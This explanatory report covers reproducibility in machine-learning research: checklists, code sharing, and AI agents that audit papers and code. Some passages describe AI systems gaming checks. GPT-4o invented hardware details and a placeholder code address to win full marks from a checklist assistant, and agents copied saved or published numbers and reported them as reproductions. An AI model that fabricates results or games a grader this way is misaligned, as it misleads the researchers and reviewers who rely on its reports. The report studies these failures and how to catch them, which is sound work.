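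The repairs were often mundane. In one release, the program that loaded the test images gave all 10,000 of them the same label. With the original code, one agent measured a model's error score as 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. After Opus 5 corrected the labels, the score for that model fell to 2.288. In another case, the paper didn't explain how to combine four distances into one number. An agent reported their sum, 60, but the paper had reported their average, 15.

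Every paper appears in both conditions, so differences in how careful the authors were cannot explain the gain. This is an advantage over the other studies of machine learning. But all the papers already had public code, so the experiment measures only the effect of improving a release, not the effect of releasing code in the first place.

Wang and colleagues also removed one part of the improved release at a time, along with any description of it elsewhere. They did this for 287 measurements from 12 papers, with a single model.

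| Release | Success |
|---|---|
| Original code | 73.9% |
| Code, scripts and logs left over from an earlier attempt | 81.2% |
| Full improved release | 93.0% |
| Without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Without the installation procedure | 88.5% |
| Without the guide | 89.2% |
| Without the experiment scripts | 89.9% |

Removing any one of the four parts reduced success by at most 5.2 points, because the agent could often make up for the missing part with the others. These losses are weak evidence of how the parts rank in importance, because they differ by only about two points, the researchers ran this test once, and measurements from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together.

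The choice of measurements inflates both main success rates. The researchers started with 1,463 measurements and kept only those for which the five human reproducers had already used the original code to get results compatible with the paper. That excluded the 30% hardest to reproduce, including 186 for which missing files or faulty code stopped the work. If every excluded measurement counted as a failure, the two rates would be about 54% and 65% (own calculation). The selection helps to explain why these agents did so much better than those in the previous study, although most of these agents were also stronger models. Because the hardest cases were excluded, the study doesn't show how much an improved release would help with them.

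A second difficulty is that the improved releases contain Opus 5's solutions as well as documentation. Opus 5 had already tried to reproduce each paper and wrote down what it had learned, so the next agent could build on that work. Testing agents with the leftover files from an ordinary attempt partly controlled for this. Those files raised success by 7.3 points, and the organised release added another 11.8. However, the leftover files and the organised release came from separate attempts, so some of the second gain may reflect a better attempt rather than better organisation.

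Improved releases can also pass on mistakes. Across the four models, 813 failures with the original code became successes with the improved releases, but 136 successes became failures. Some of the new failures involved experiments that are sensitive to hardware or vary a lot. A wrong decision in a guide could be worse than no guide, because every later user will follow it and get the same wrong number. Even a number that matches the paper's may not be good evidence for the paper's claim.

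These results seem to conflict with the claim that poor code documentation hardly matters. Both findings could hold if a person with 40 hours can repair a bad release enough to match at least one experiment, while an agent that has to produce every figure in the main tables needs more guidance. But the newer evidence on this point is better, because it covers 36 papers with code instead of seven and compares each paper with itself.

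It also supports the 2022 recommendations of Arvan and colleagues, who wanted conferences to require self-contained artefacts and suggested that authors add small-scale experiments and an explicit script for each result. Building the improved releases cost about $140 per paper in model use, not counting processor time or human checks. Wang and colleagues would like authors to build such releases before submitting a paper, when they can still correct the text and code, and somebody on the team probably still remembers details such as whether to add or average the distances.

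## Has reporting in papers improved, and did checklists cause it?

Machine-learning papers report more than they did ten years ago, and far more of them come with code. Conferences introduced checklists during the same period, but code sharing was rising before the first one. The best evidence that a checklist changed what authors report is for a smaller item, the hardware they used.

The usual baseline is *State of the Art: Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in which Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo checked 400 papers by hand for 20 pieces of information. They drew the papers at random from AAAI and IJCAI, two broad AI conferences, between 2013 and 2016. According to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), no paper documented everything that Gundersen and Kjensmo considered necessary for reproducing it, and papers typically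 documented only 20% to 30% of that information.

That score is low partly because it counts details that aren't always needed to repeat an experiment. Only 17 of the 400 papers stated a hypothesis and only five named a research method, but a stranger could repeat the moth experiment without either. It is more worrying that, of the 325 papers with experiments, only 29 shared code for their method and 18 for the experiments themselves.

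### A language model reads 56,800 papers

The field's five leading conferences published about 12,000 papers in 2024, too many to score by hand. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to process all 56,800 main-track papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The model classified 52,328 of them as empirical. It also answered seven yes-or-no questions about each paper and quoted the text supporting each answer.

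The team refined its instructions for the model using Gundersen and Kjensmo's 400 papers, after correcting some of the old labels. It then labelled 160 random papers from the full collection by hand and compared these labels with the model's. The last two columns below are this report's calculations from the published error rates.

| Item | What earned a "yes" | Hand-scored papers, 2013–2016 | Check on 160 papers: "yes" by hand | Check on 160 papers: "yes" by the model |
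|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | A link, or a clear statement that the authors provide the code | 9% | 74 | 81 |
| Open data | A well-known public dataset, or a link or full citation to another | 53% | 119 | 124 |
| Data splits | Sizes, proportions or a citation for the splits | 39% | 55 | 53 |
| Pseudocode | A labelled algorithm or a structured list of steps | 54% | 70 | 79 |
| Hardware | Specific details, such as the processor model | 27% | 55 | 57 |
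| Software | Names with version numbers | 14% | 14 | 18 |
| Experiment setup | Specific settings, such as hyperparameters, in the main text | 69% | 101 | 131 |

The model's labels matched the human labels for 93% of the papers on code and 94% on data, but only 80% on the experiment setup. It overestimated reporting on every item except data splits. The published percentages are therefore probably somewhat high, especially for the experiment setup, but errors of this size could not produce the trends the team found.

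Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share using open data rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The share that documented at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, but only 1.7% documented all seven in 2024, up from 0.1%.

These figures show that authors report more about their work and more often say that they share it. They don't show how good the shared material is, because the model could not open links. If the moth researchers had published only their cropping function, they would still have received a "yes" for open code. Gundersen and Kjensmo had a separate item for the code that runs the experiments, but Coakley and colleagues dropped it because too few of the papers in Gundersen and Kjensmo's sample met it to test the model reliably.

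None of the seven items covers error bars, random seeds or the number of runs, so the trends don't show whether authors now report how much their results vary. Unreported variation was the main problem that Henderson and colleagues exposed in reinforcement learning.

### Where the 64% reproducibility rate comes from

Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of empirical papers were reproducible in 2024, up from 28% in 2014. They based these estimates on the earlier study of 22 highly cited papers, which found success rates of 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone. They applied those rates to the share of papers in each group and did not try to reproduce any of the papers themselves.

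In 2014, 11% of papers had both code and open data, and another 57% had open data only:

0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28

In 2024, the shares were 64% and 27%:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The two success rates are the same in both years, so the whole increase comes from changes in what authors share. It is therefore circular for the team to write that the rise "demonstrates the tangible impact of increased code and data sharing", because the calculation already assumes that impact. The estimate would have risen just as much if shared code had become worse every year.

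The two rates come from only 22 papers, and modest changes to the assumptions alter the result substantially (own calculations, except for the first row).

| Assumption | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 28% | 64% |
| Both success rates at the bottom of their 95% confidence intervals | 14% | 35% |
| Both success rates at the top of those intervals | 44% | 78% |
| The two papers with compiled programs count as papers with code | 29% | 53% |
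| Papers with private data left out of the total | 42% | 70% |

The team says it excluded papers with private data from the estimate in the last row because nobody knows how many of them are reproducible. However, those papers stay in the total and add nothing to the sum, which has the same effect as assuming that none of them can be reproduced. They made up 32% of papers in 2014 and 9% in 2024, so the estimate rises partly because private data became less common. Removing them from the total as well makes the estimate rise from 42% to 70% instead of more than doubling.

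There is also little reason to expect success rates to stay the same for 11 years. The 22 papers date from 2012 to 2016, when sharing code was unusual and those who did it were probably keen. Many authors in 2024 share because everyone else does, and may take less care. But common frameworks such as PyTorch have made other people's code easier to run. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain" and say they found no better data for a calculation on this scale. That is fair, but the 64% is better treated as an illustration than a measurement. The figures on sharing are much more reliable.

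### Did checklists speed up the improvement?

To test the effect of checklists, the team fitted two straight lines to each item at each conference, one for the years before the conference adopted its checklist and one for the years after. If the checklist helped, the second line should be steeper. Seven items at five conferences gave 35 comparisons, and the slope increased in 15 of them. Chance would give about 17 or 18, so this is no evidence that checklists made reporting improve faster (p = 0.84).

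Hardware was the exception, as its slope increased at all five conferences. The table shows its slopes next to those for open code, in percentage points per year.

| Conference | Checklist or guideline from | Open code, before → after | Hardware, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | 5.0 → 4.9 | 0.8 → 11.7 |
| AAAI | 2021 | 4.5 → 4.4 | 1.1 → 1.9 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | 4.8 → 5.2 | −0.3 → 1.2 |
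| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | 4.9 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 2.2 |
| ICML | 2023 | 5.7 → 1.4 | 1.6 → 7.4 |

The strongest part of this evidence is that code sharing was already growing by about five percentage points a year at each conference before that conference introduced a checklist, so checklists cannot have started the growth. Free hosting, common frameworks and researchers' wish for others to build on their work are more likely causes.

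It is much less clear whether checklists added anything afterwards, because the test is weak. It counts only the direction of each change, so a fall of 0.05 points a year in the slope for code at AAAI cancels out a gain of almost 11 points a year for hardware at NeurIPS.

The test also treats the 35 comparisons as independent. But many researchers submit to several of these conferences, and someone who gets used to naming a processor in NeurIPS papers will probably do the same for ICML. The NeurIPS checklist could therefore have improved reporting at the other conferences before they had their own checklists, making those later checklists look useless.

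Some items had little room to improve. Once 90% of papers use open data, the share can't keep rising by three or four points a year, whatever the conference does. The slope for open data fell at AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS, and all three count as failures of the checklist under this test.

For ICML, the "after" line runs through only two years, 2023 and 2024, so its slope is just the difference between them. ICML also may not belong in the test, since its 2026 author instructions contain no checklist.

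Looking for a change in slope can also miss the effect of a checklist that works immediately. Suppose 30% of papers name their hardware, the conference adds a question about it, and the share jumps to 60% in the first year and then grows as slowly as before. The checklist has doubled reporting, but the slope is the same before and after the jump.

Finally, there was no control group of similar conferences that never adopted a checklist. The best substitute is to compare the items that each conference's rules asked about with those they did not, which the team's supplement lists. Of the 35 comparisons, slopes increased in 12 of the 26 for items that the conference asked about (46%) and in three of the nine for items that it did not (33%, own calculation). The difference is in the expected direction but is far too small to mean much with so few comparisons.

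The same comparison makes the hardware result more convincing. The slope rose by almost 11 points a year at NeurIPS and almost six at ICML, which both asked about hardware, but by only about half a point at ICLR, whose guideline doesn't. The checklist probably caused much of the change at NeurIPS. Authors know what computer they used and can add it in one sentence, so a reminder is enough. A reminder is less likely to persuade them to run an experiment ten more times or clean up a year's worth of code, because those tasks take much more work.

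#### When the checklist itself counts as reporting

NeurIPS publishes each paper's completed checklist in the same file as the paper. Coakley and colleagues gave the model the full text of each file, and they don't describe removing the checklist. The model could therefore have counted an author's "yes" on the checklist as evidence that the paper reported something.

This happened at least once. The supplement shows the model's answers for ten of the 160 hand-labelled papers. For one of them, from NeurIPS 2022, the model answered "yes" on open code, while the human label was "no". The only text the model quoted was the checklist's own question about code, followed by "[Yes]".

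The problem is probably worse for code than for hardware, because the instructions let the model accept a clear statement that the code was in the supplementary material, and a ticked box looks much like one. For hardware, the instructions required specific details. When the checklist in a NeurIPS 2024 paper referred readers to an appendix for the computing resources, the model answered "no" because the appendix did not name any hardware. In the 160-paper check, it wrongly marked only three papers as naming their hardware. The rise in hardware reporting at NeurIPS is therefore probably real, although some papers may name their processor only in the checklist.

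Ticked boxes would make the checklist look more effective than it was, so they also can't explain why the test found so little effect. They do make the share of NeurIPS papers with open code less certain. The team published the quotations behind the model's answers for all 56,800 papers, so anyone could count how many of the quotations came from a checklist.

### What authors' own answers show

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four natural language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to fill in the checklist but did not have to include any of the information in their papers. The study compared these answers with 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist, that Dodge and other colleagues had checked by hand. Reporting was higher in the later set on eight of the ten items common to both.

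This comparison favours the checklist because it sets authors' claims about their own papers against an outsider's reading of older ones. At NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers confirmed only about seven in ten of the claims that a submission came with code. Magnusson and colleagues note that a similar error would reduce their figure for code from 46% to about 33%. Authors' optimism may therefore explain some of the eight increases. But the comparison also favours the 2018 sample in one way, because that sample contained only experimental papers, to which more of the items apply.

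Any improvement the checklist brought seems to have come all at once. Answers hardly differed among the four conferences, and Magnusson and colleagues conclude that reporting stagnated after the first rise. But the conferences took place within about a year of one another, too short a time to establish a trend.

Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted. The exception was a group of 664 submissions, about 6%, that had "yes" for every answer. Their acceptance rates were between 3 and 10 points below the average at each conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors were clicking through the form to finish their submission. The low acceptance rates also suggest that reviewers were judging the papers rather than the number of ticks.

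The checklist answers also showed that about 44% of submissions presented new data, and 29% of those did not offer the data for download. Only one of the 19 items covered how authors collected new data, although collection involves many decisions, such as what to tell the people who label the examples.

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers to make authors more accountable. The EMNLP conference did so in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao examined the published answers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Of the 1,809 checklists in the main track, 281 (15.5%) contained contradictory answers. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any scientific artefacts, then said they had documented them.

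Jinnath and Zhao also call 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers inadequate because they had ten words or fewer. This standard is too harsh. "We trained once because each run costs $50,000" has only eight words and is a good explanation. Authors left the explanation blank in 213 of 2,074 cases, about 10%. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, particularly since the authors apparently knew their answers would become public. But without unpublished checklists to compare them with, these figures can't show whether publication made authors more careful.

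### Stronger rules in medical journals

Medical research is a useful comparison because many medical papers also use statistics or machine learning to make predictions, such as a patient's risk of stroke. TRIPOD is a widely used guideline on what such papers should report. For *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues used a language model to examine 3,967 open-access articles that cite TRIPOD or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI.

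The team counted 482 of the medical articles (12.2%) as sharing code. They could download a repository with code in it for only 380 (9.6%, own calculation), and relied on the authors' statements for the rest. The share was 15.8% in 2025, compared with the 69% that Coakley and colleagues found at AI conferences in 2024. The medical count was stricter because it excluded broken links. But including the 38 links that the team could not resolve would raise the overall figure only to about 13% (own calculation), so machine-learning researchers do share much more code.

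The two versions of TRIPOD provide a rough test of whether asking authors to share code works. The update, TRIPOD+AI, encourages code sharing, while the original checklist does not mention it. Among articles from 2025, 29.7% of those citing only the update shared their code, compared with 11.8% of those citing only the original. The request may have helped, but authors who cite a guideline about AI are also more likely to come from fields where sharing code is normal.

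The differences between journals were even larger. In 17 of the 71 journals with more than ten articles in the review, no article shared code. In *npj Digital Medicine*, 57.1% of articles did, and the journal's editors reserve the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable. NeurIPS, by contrast, tells its reviewers not to reject most papers for that reason. This is some evidence that a credible threat of rejection increases code sharing more than a checklist does, although *npj Digital Medicine* had only 28 articles in the review and may attract authors who would share code anyway.

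Even so, much of the code was hard to reuse. Most of the 380 repositories had a README file, but only 21.6% gave version numbers for the software the code needed. Of the 286 whose programs involved randomness, 64.3% fixed the random seed. Coakley and colleagues would have counted all of these papers equally as having open code.

### Does better documentation lead to better reproduction?

Most of this research measures what authors report, on the assumption that better reporting makes their work easier to reproduce. *From Guidelines to Practice* (Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel, 2026) criticises this assumption and tests it in computational social science. In 47 sessions, the researchers watched people try to run published methods, such as a program that sorts posts by topic. Some participants received ordinary repositories from GitHub or Hugging Face. Others received versions that the researchers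 had documented according to a checklist, and a third group received these documented versions with the software already installed.

The checklist-based documentation substantially reduced errors, and the group with the software installed had the highest success rate and the shortest times. The ordinary repositories contained different but comparable implementations of the same methods, so documentation may not explain the whole difference. The result still supports checklists for preparing a repository, but conference checklists mostly cover what the paper says.

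### An assistant that checked the checklist

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, tried to make the NeurIPS 2024 checklist more accurate. Authors could upload a paper before the deadline, and the language model GPT-4 compared each of their 15 checklist answers with the text and suggested improvements. Only the authors saw the results. They made 234 submissions, some of them repeat attempts with the same paper.

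About 70% of the authors who answered the follow-up survey found the assistant useful, and about as many planned to revise their paper or checklist. But only 63 people answered, all of them volunteers. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about the assistant being too strict. The assistant recommended changes to at least eight of the 15 answers in every submission, so it could have done little to help a conference tell careful authors from careless ones.

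Authors seem to have improved their checklist responses more than their papers. In the survey, 14 said they would write better explanations for their answers, while six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. Of the 40 pairs of repeat submissions, 39 had at least one changed explanation, and more than half of the changed explanations at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes", which may mean they added some.

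Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could get higher scores from the assistant by rewriting only their explanations. They had a separate model, GPT-4o, revise the explanations in response to the assistant's feedback, leaving the papers unchanged. After three attempts, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new explanations were false. GPT-4o described hardware that did not appear in the paper and made up a placeholder address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

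Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and would probably catch the invented hardware, since the paper never mentions it. But they would not solve the whole problem. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that the assistant can check only that a paper claims to report error bars, and that an author who invents results can invent error bars too. The assistant also ignored figures and external links, so it could not have known whether a link to the code worked.

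## What do AI agents find when they check papers and code?

The NeurIPS checklist assistant had access only to the paper. An AI agent can also search the repository and run the released code to check whether it produces the published numbers. In 2026 researchers and volunteers used such agents on more than three thousand machine-learning papers. The agents often found that code was missing or differed from the paper's description. They also found some real errors and made some false accusations.

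### From a claim to a finding

An agent begins by listing claims it can test. In the moth paper, the main claim is that the new crops raise accuracy from 91% to 93%. In its guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face tells them to start this way and to keep a separate page of notes for each claim.

The agent then looks for the code behind each claim. For the 93% figure, it has to find the programs that crop the photographs, train the network and score it, and work out how they fit together. If the authors released only the cropping function, the agent cannot continue and reports missing code.

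If a paper's code is available, an agent can read it or run it. Reading it requires neither the data nor a powerful computer. The agent may find that the program makes 50 passes through the photographs instead of the 20 reported in the paper, or that it puts photographs of the same moth in both the training and test sets. Running the code shows whether it works and what result it produces, but a full run may take days. Many agents therefore run only a small part, such as scoring a network that the authors have already trained.

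Some systems combine these approaches. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes *ReAgent*, which checks papers that other agents have written. It reads the code claim by claim and also runs it. Madeleine Udell, who studies optimisation at Stanford, describes a more demanding procedure in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (2026). Her agents first rebuild the experiments from the paper alone, and only then run the authors' programs. If the results disagree, either the text is incomplete or one of the programs is wrong.

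Comparing a script's output with the paper takes some judgement. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) gives an invented example in which a script prints errors of 0.64 and 0.36 for two models, while the paper reports 0.80 and 0.60. The paper's figures are the square roots of the script's. The script had left out this last step, so the paper was right and the code needed a one-line fix.

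Finally, a second agent tries to refute each finding. If the first agent reported that the training program was missing, the second might look for it under another name. If the first got 92.6% instead of 93%, the second might check whether a different random seed could explain the difference. This should remove many false alarms, though it may also remove some true findings that are hard to prove.

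A separate checking pass is probably better than an instruction to be careful. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) reports that telling agents to verify their answers had little effect on how they checked them, while giving them a dedicated verification tool changed their behaviour substantially. Those agents were operating published scientific models rather than auditing papers, but an auditor could easily have the same weakness.

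### What AuditOwl found in 100 NeurIPS papers

*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, which won MLRC's Best Paper Award, gives the best picture of ordinary papers because it started from a random sample. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 empirical papers from the conference's main track and checked them with a system called AuditOwl. They retrieved code for 87 of them. For just 8% of papers, the agent found code that produced every result it had traced.

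The 8% sounds worse than it is. If the moth researchers had released everything behind their main comparison but forgotten the script for one minor figure, they would fail this test just as a team that released almost nothing would. The agent may also have overlooked some code. Still, a reader might reasonably expect a linked repository to contain all the experiments, and it usually doesn't.

AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were either missing parts of the code or code that differed from the paper's description. The rest included ordinary bugs and serious flaws in method.

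Eleven machine-learning researchers then judged 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They considered two incorrect (1.7%) and another ten trivial. Given the sample size, the true share of incorrect findings could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6% (own calculation, Wilson method). Even 6% would be low enough for authors to take the reports seriously. The agent cited the relevant lines of the paper and the code, and backed about half of its findings with a small test that anyone could run, so the researchers could check the findings themselves.

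This check covered only what AuditOwl reported, so it didn't measure what the system missed. Other tests suggest that agents miss a lot. Udell cites SciCoQA, a collection of 92 real discrepancies between papers and code. The best model found 46.7% of them. An agent reporting few problems is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

In Udell's own audits, agents examined 50 papers from two optimisation journals and produced 1,105 candidate findings, about 22 per paper. When she presented them in August 2026, authors and experts had not yet confirmed them, so the examples below show the range of problems agents look for, but some may be false alarms.

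| Kind of problem | Candidate finding |
|---|---|
| Missing material | All 48 runs of one comparison method are absent, so nobody can redraw the figure |
| Paper and code differ | The proof uses straight-line distance, but the code adds up absolute differences |
| Bug | The program divides by the wrong sample count, which makes every confidence interval 41% too wide |
| Invalid test | The authors test a method for filling gaps in a table only on entries that they used to fit it |
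| Overstated result | The paper claims a 2.5-fold speed-up, but the released timings show a 1.32-fold one |

The wide confidence intervals make the results look less certain than they are, so the bug may have hurt the authors' case. The invalid test is much more serious, because a method can do very well on entries it has already seen and still fill no gaps correctly.

Udell's team audited its own work first. A program in its benchmark assumed that every dataset used the labels −1 and +1, but some used 0 and 1, and others used 1 and 2. This made 10 of the 66 test problems degenerate.

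### Do agents find the problems that users run into?

An agent could report many real discrepancies that cause no one any trouble. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared agents' findings with complaints from people who had tried to use the code. The complaints came from GitHub, where users can report a problem with a repository by opening an "issue". The team collected issues for papers from NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026, then used a language model to select those about reproducibility. This gave them 7,553 complaints about the code of 1,149 papers.

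In each group of papers, between 52% and 59% of the complaints concerned what the team calls a "silent wrong setup", in which the code runs without an error message but is configured wrongly. Other complaints were about programs that crashed, immediately or after a while, or gave a wrong number without warning. A silent fault can waste months, compared with an afternoon for a crash, because the user may blame the method or their own data. Testing only whether the code runs would miss most of what users complain about.

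The complaints don't measure how common such problems are, because the team started with more than 12,000 accepted papers and kept only those with at least one relevant complaint. A repository without complaints may be excellent, or nobody may have tried to use it.

The team gave four agents each paper and a copy of its repository. The agents could read the code but not run it, and they had no access to the complaints, the code's history or the internet. If the authors had already dealt with a complaint, the copy dated from just before the complaint. The agents listed the problems they thought users were most likely to meet, and a language model compared the first ten with the real complaints.

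| Result of the best agent, GPT-5.5, on ICLR 2026 papers | Same problem | Same or related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complaints that it anticipated | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Papers where it anticipated at least one complaint | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Papers where it anticipated every complaint | 34.8% | 65.6% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the 89.7%, but that measure is generous because a finding counts as related even if, for instance, it identifies a different fault in the same evaluation programs. An agent with ten guesses has a good chance of finding something related, especially if users have complained about many things. The 25.4% better shows how often an agent would have told the authors exactly what to fix. That is still useful, given that the agent never ran the code.

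The team also measured false alarms, using 150 complaints for which it had a clear repair. It gave the agents the repaired code and counted how often they still reported the old problem. The rates were low, from 1.4% to 3.5% of papers, but they don't include any other problems the agents wrongly reported in the same repository. The human check of AuditOwl's findings is much better evidence that agents can avoid false alarms.

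### 2,226 ICML papers in 19 days

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a company that builds tools for reading research papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Participants published a logbook of each attempt's experiments, results and failures. The first 750 to sign up and ask could get $20 of processor time, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026).

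The event, ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, was far larger than any earlier round of MLRC. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of those papers, and every claim in 266 of them (12%, own calculation). In 23% of papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

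The participants found real errors, and the confirmed cases include a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in its theory. In another paper, the meaningless tokens that pad short texts to a standard length had distorted the evaluation. When the organisers contacted them, several authors confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers.

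The percentages are much less informative about ICML papers as a whole. Participants chose which papers to attempt, and many claims remained open because materials were missing or the test was too small. The 49% of papers without a verified claim therefore include many that nobody tested properly.

The judge was also a language model, and it read the logbook without repeating the experiment. Under Hugging Face's (2026) published rules, it gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a "toy" version at reduced scale, and none for anything else. Scoring confirmations and refutations equally was sensible, since it gave participants no reason to prefer either. But an inconclusive result earned nothing, so participants who wanted points had a reason to report a verdict even when they were unsure.

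A "full reproduction" could also differ considerably from the original. If a paper's system used a commercial language model that was not itself the contribution, participants could substitute a comparable open model. This saved money and tested whether the result depended on one company's product, but if the reproduction failed, the new model might have been the cause.

The quality of the checks varied a great deal. JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* is a logbook on a paper about running language models faster across cloud and local computers. The experiment was to give a small Claude model ten mathematics problems, of which it solved seven. This is described in the logbook as a toy-scale test, but it has almost no bearing on whether the paper's system is fast.

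#### How two agents reached opposite verdicts

The participant ProCreations came second on the leaderboard with 352 logbooks, behind a leader with 363, or about 19 a day. In a reply to ProCreations, another user recounted the published verdicts and found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of the 267 claims marked as falsified in ProCreations's logbooks, 142 were marked as verified in the logbooks of other participants' agents.

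One disputed claim was a mathematical statement about a parameter that could take values up to and including two-thirds. ProCreations's agent tested the statement at exactly two-thirds, in 60 versions of the model, and found it false there. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, in three versions, and found that the statement held. That agent had also tried 0.66, where the statement seemed to fail, but attributed this to the calculation converging slowly.

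Both logbooks accurately described what the agents had done, and the judge accepted both. But the first test was better because the statement covered two-thirds, and a mathematician comparing the two would have seen this quickly. The judge marked each logbook on its own evidence, so each verdict described only one attempt, and people still had to combine several attempts into a conclusion about the paper.

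#### A withdrawn accusation

Some falsifications turned out to be wrong. Dong and colleagues describe a case in which the organisers said that a paper's result was incorrect, then withdrew the claim after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. If a paper reports 40 milliseconds and a program prints 0.04 seconds, an agent that ignores the units will conclude that the paper is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

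Anyone who compared the two numbers would probably have suspected the units. But an agent can produce accusations faster than people can read them, so there is a danger that nobody will check. Mistaken public accusations can also hurt authors before anyone corrects the mistake, particularly students with only one or two papers.

### When a failed run needs no repair

STAI-X 2026, a small machine-learning conference, was more cautious. It used agents to check all 36 of its accepted papers before publication and involved the authors throughout. Dong and colleagues designed the procedure and reported the results.

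Authors first filled in a checklist with one row for each table or figure that reported an experiment. For each one, they gave the command that produces it, the expected output, how far a new result might differ, and how long the program takes. They also stated whether outsiders could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and why. This checklist is far more specific than the NeurIPS one, and an agent can test most of the answers.

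One agent then had up to 30 minutes to check each result. It recorded whether the code had produced any new output, what had gone wrong, and whether the output matched the paper. People compared the plots by eye. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided separately whether the authors needed to do anything, considering their checklist answers, the time available and the conference's rules. Human reviewers had to approve each request before it went to the authors.

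The agents checked 133 results, and 85 of the checks produced no new output.

| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced new output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Code produced no new output | 17 | 68 | 85 |

The conference decided that authors had nothing to repair in 68 of the 85 failed runs. An experiment might have needed five hours on a processor that the conference didn't have, or data that the authors had already said were private. Checking only for failed runs would have missed three results where the code ran but its output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

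Authors needed to act on 20% of the results where the code produced nothing, compared with 6% of those where it produced something (own calculation). A failed run is therefore a good reason to look more closely, as long as somebody then finds out why it failed.

Finding no reason to contact the authors also doesn't mean that an agent reproduced the result. For most of the 85, nobody knows whether the published numbers could be reproduced. Limits on time or resources restricted the check for about half of all the results. The agents ran code for a total of 6.34 hours, less than three minutes per result (own calculation), so they can't have repeated much serious training.

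#### How the 20 issues ended

The STAI-X conference raised 20 issues with the teams behind ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. The conference would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers.

The conference eventually closed all 20 cases. In nine, an agent had run the new code successfully. In six, it had confirmed only that the missing code was now present. The agent recommended keeping the other five open, but human reviewers closed two without asking the authors for anything more, in one case because the "missing" calculation was in another file. The conference closed the last three after the authors explained further. It got the authors to supply what they had promised, which is valuable, but it confirmed fewer than 20 results.

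MLSys, which has run artefact evaluation with human volunteers for years, also used an agent in 2026. According to a report by Juncheng Yang, cited by Dong and colleagues, the agent raised problems, authors fixed or explained them, and the agent checked their replies. For some papers it read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training.

Checking a run's log instead of repeating the run saves a great deal of computing, and the log can show that the run took place with the stated settings and reached the stated accuracy. But an agent has to trust that the log is genuine and belongs to the released version of the code. It also can't tell from one log how many other runs the authors discarded.

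### How automated checks go wrong

#### Copying the answer

Suppose the moth researchers' repository contains a file of saved results, including the 93%. An agent told to reproduce that number can open the file, print "93%" and report success without testing anything. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes an agent with a safeguard against this, designed to reproduce published results. According to Dong and colleagues, the system checks whether the agent calculated a result or copied it from the repository.

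Agents can also copy the answer from the paper. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social-science studies in which agents were slightly more accurate when they had the paper. But when missing materials made a result impossible to reproduce, they sometimes reported the published number instead. The auditor in *ReproBridge* was meant to catch this. One remedy is to hide the published results until the agent has finished, although it may need some of them to work out which experiment to run.

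Sometimes an agent copies results because the released code does nothing else. When the original experiments took weeks, some authors release a script that builds a table from saved results. Running it shows that the table matches the saved results, but not that the experiments produced them. An audit report should state whether the agent checked the table or the experiments.

#### Looking only where the authors point

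Dong and colleagues tested how much the authors' checklists influenced the audit. They audited each of the ten papers with issues, which had 39 results in total, three times with the completed checklist and three times with a blank one. The agents asked for action on 58.1% of results with the completed checklist and 71.8% with the blank one.

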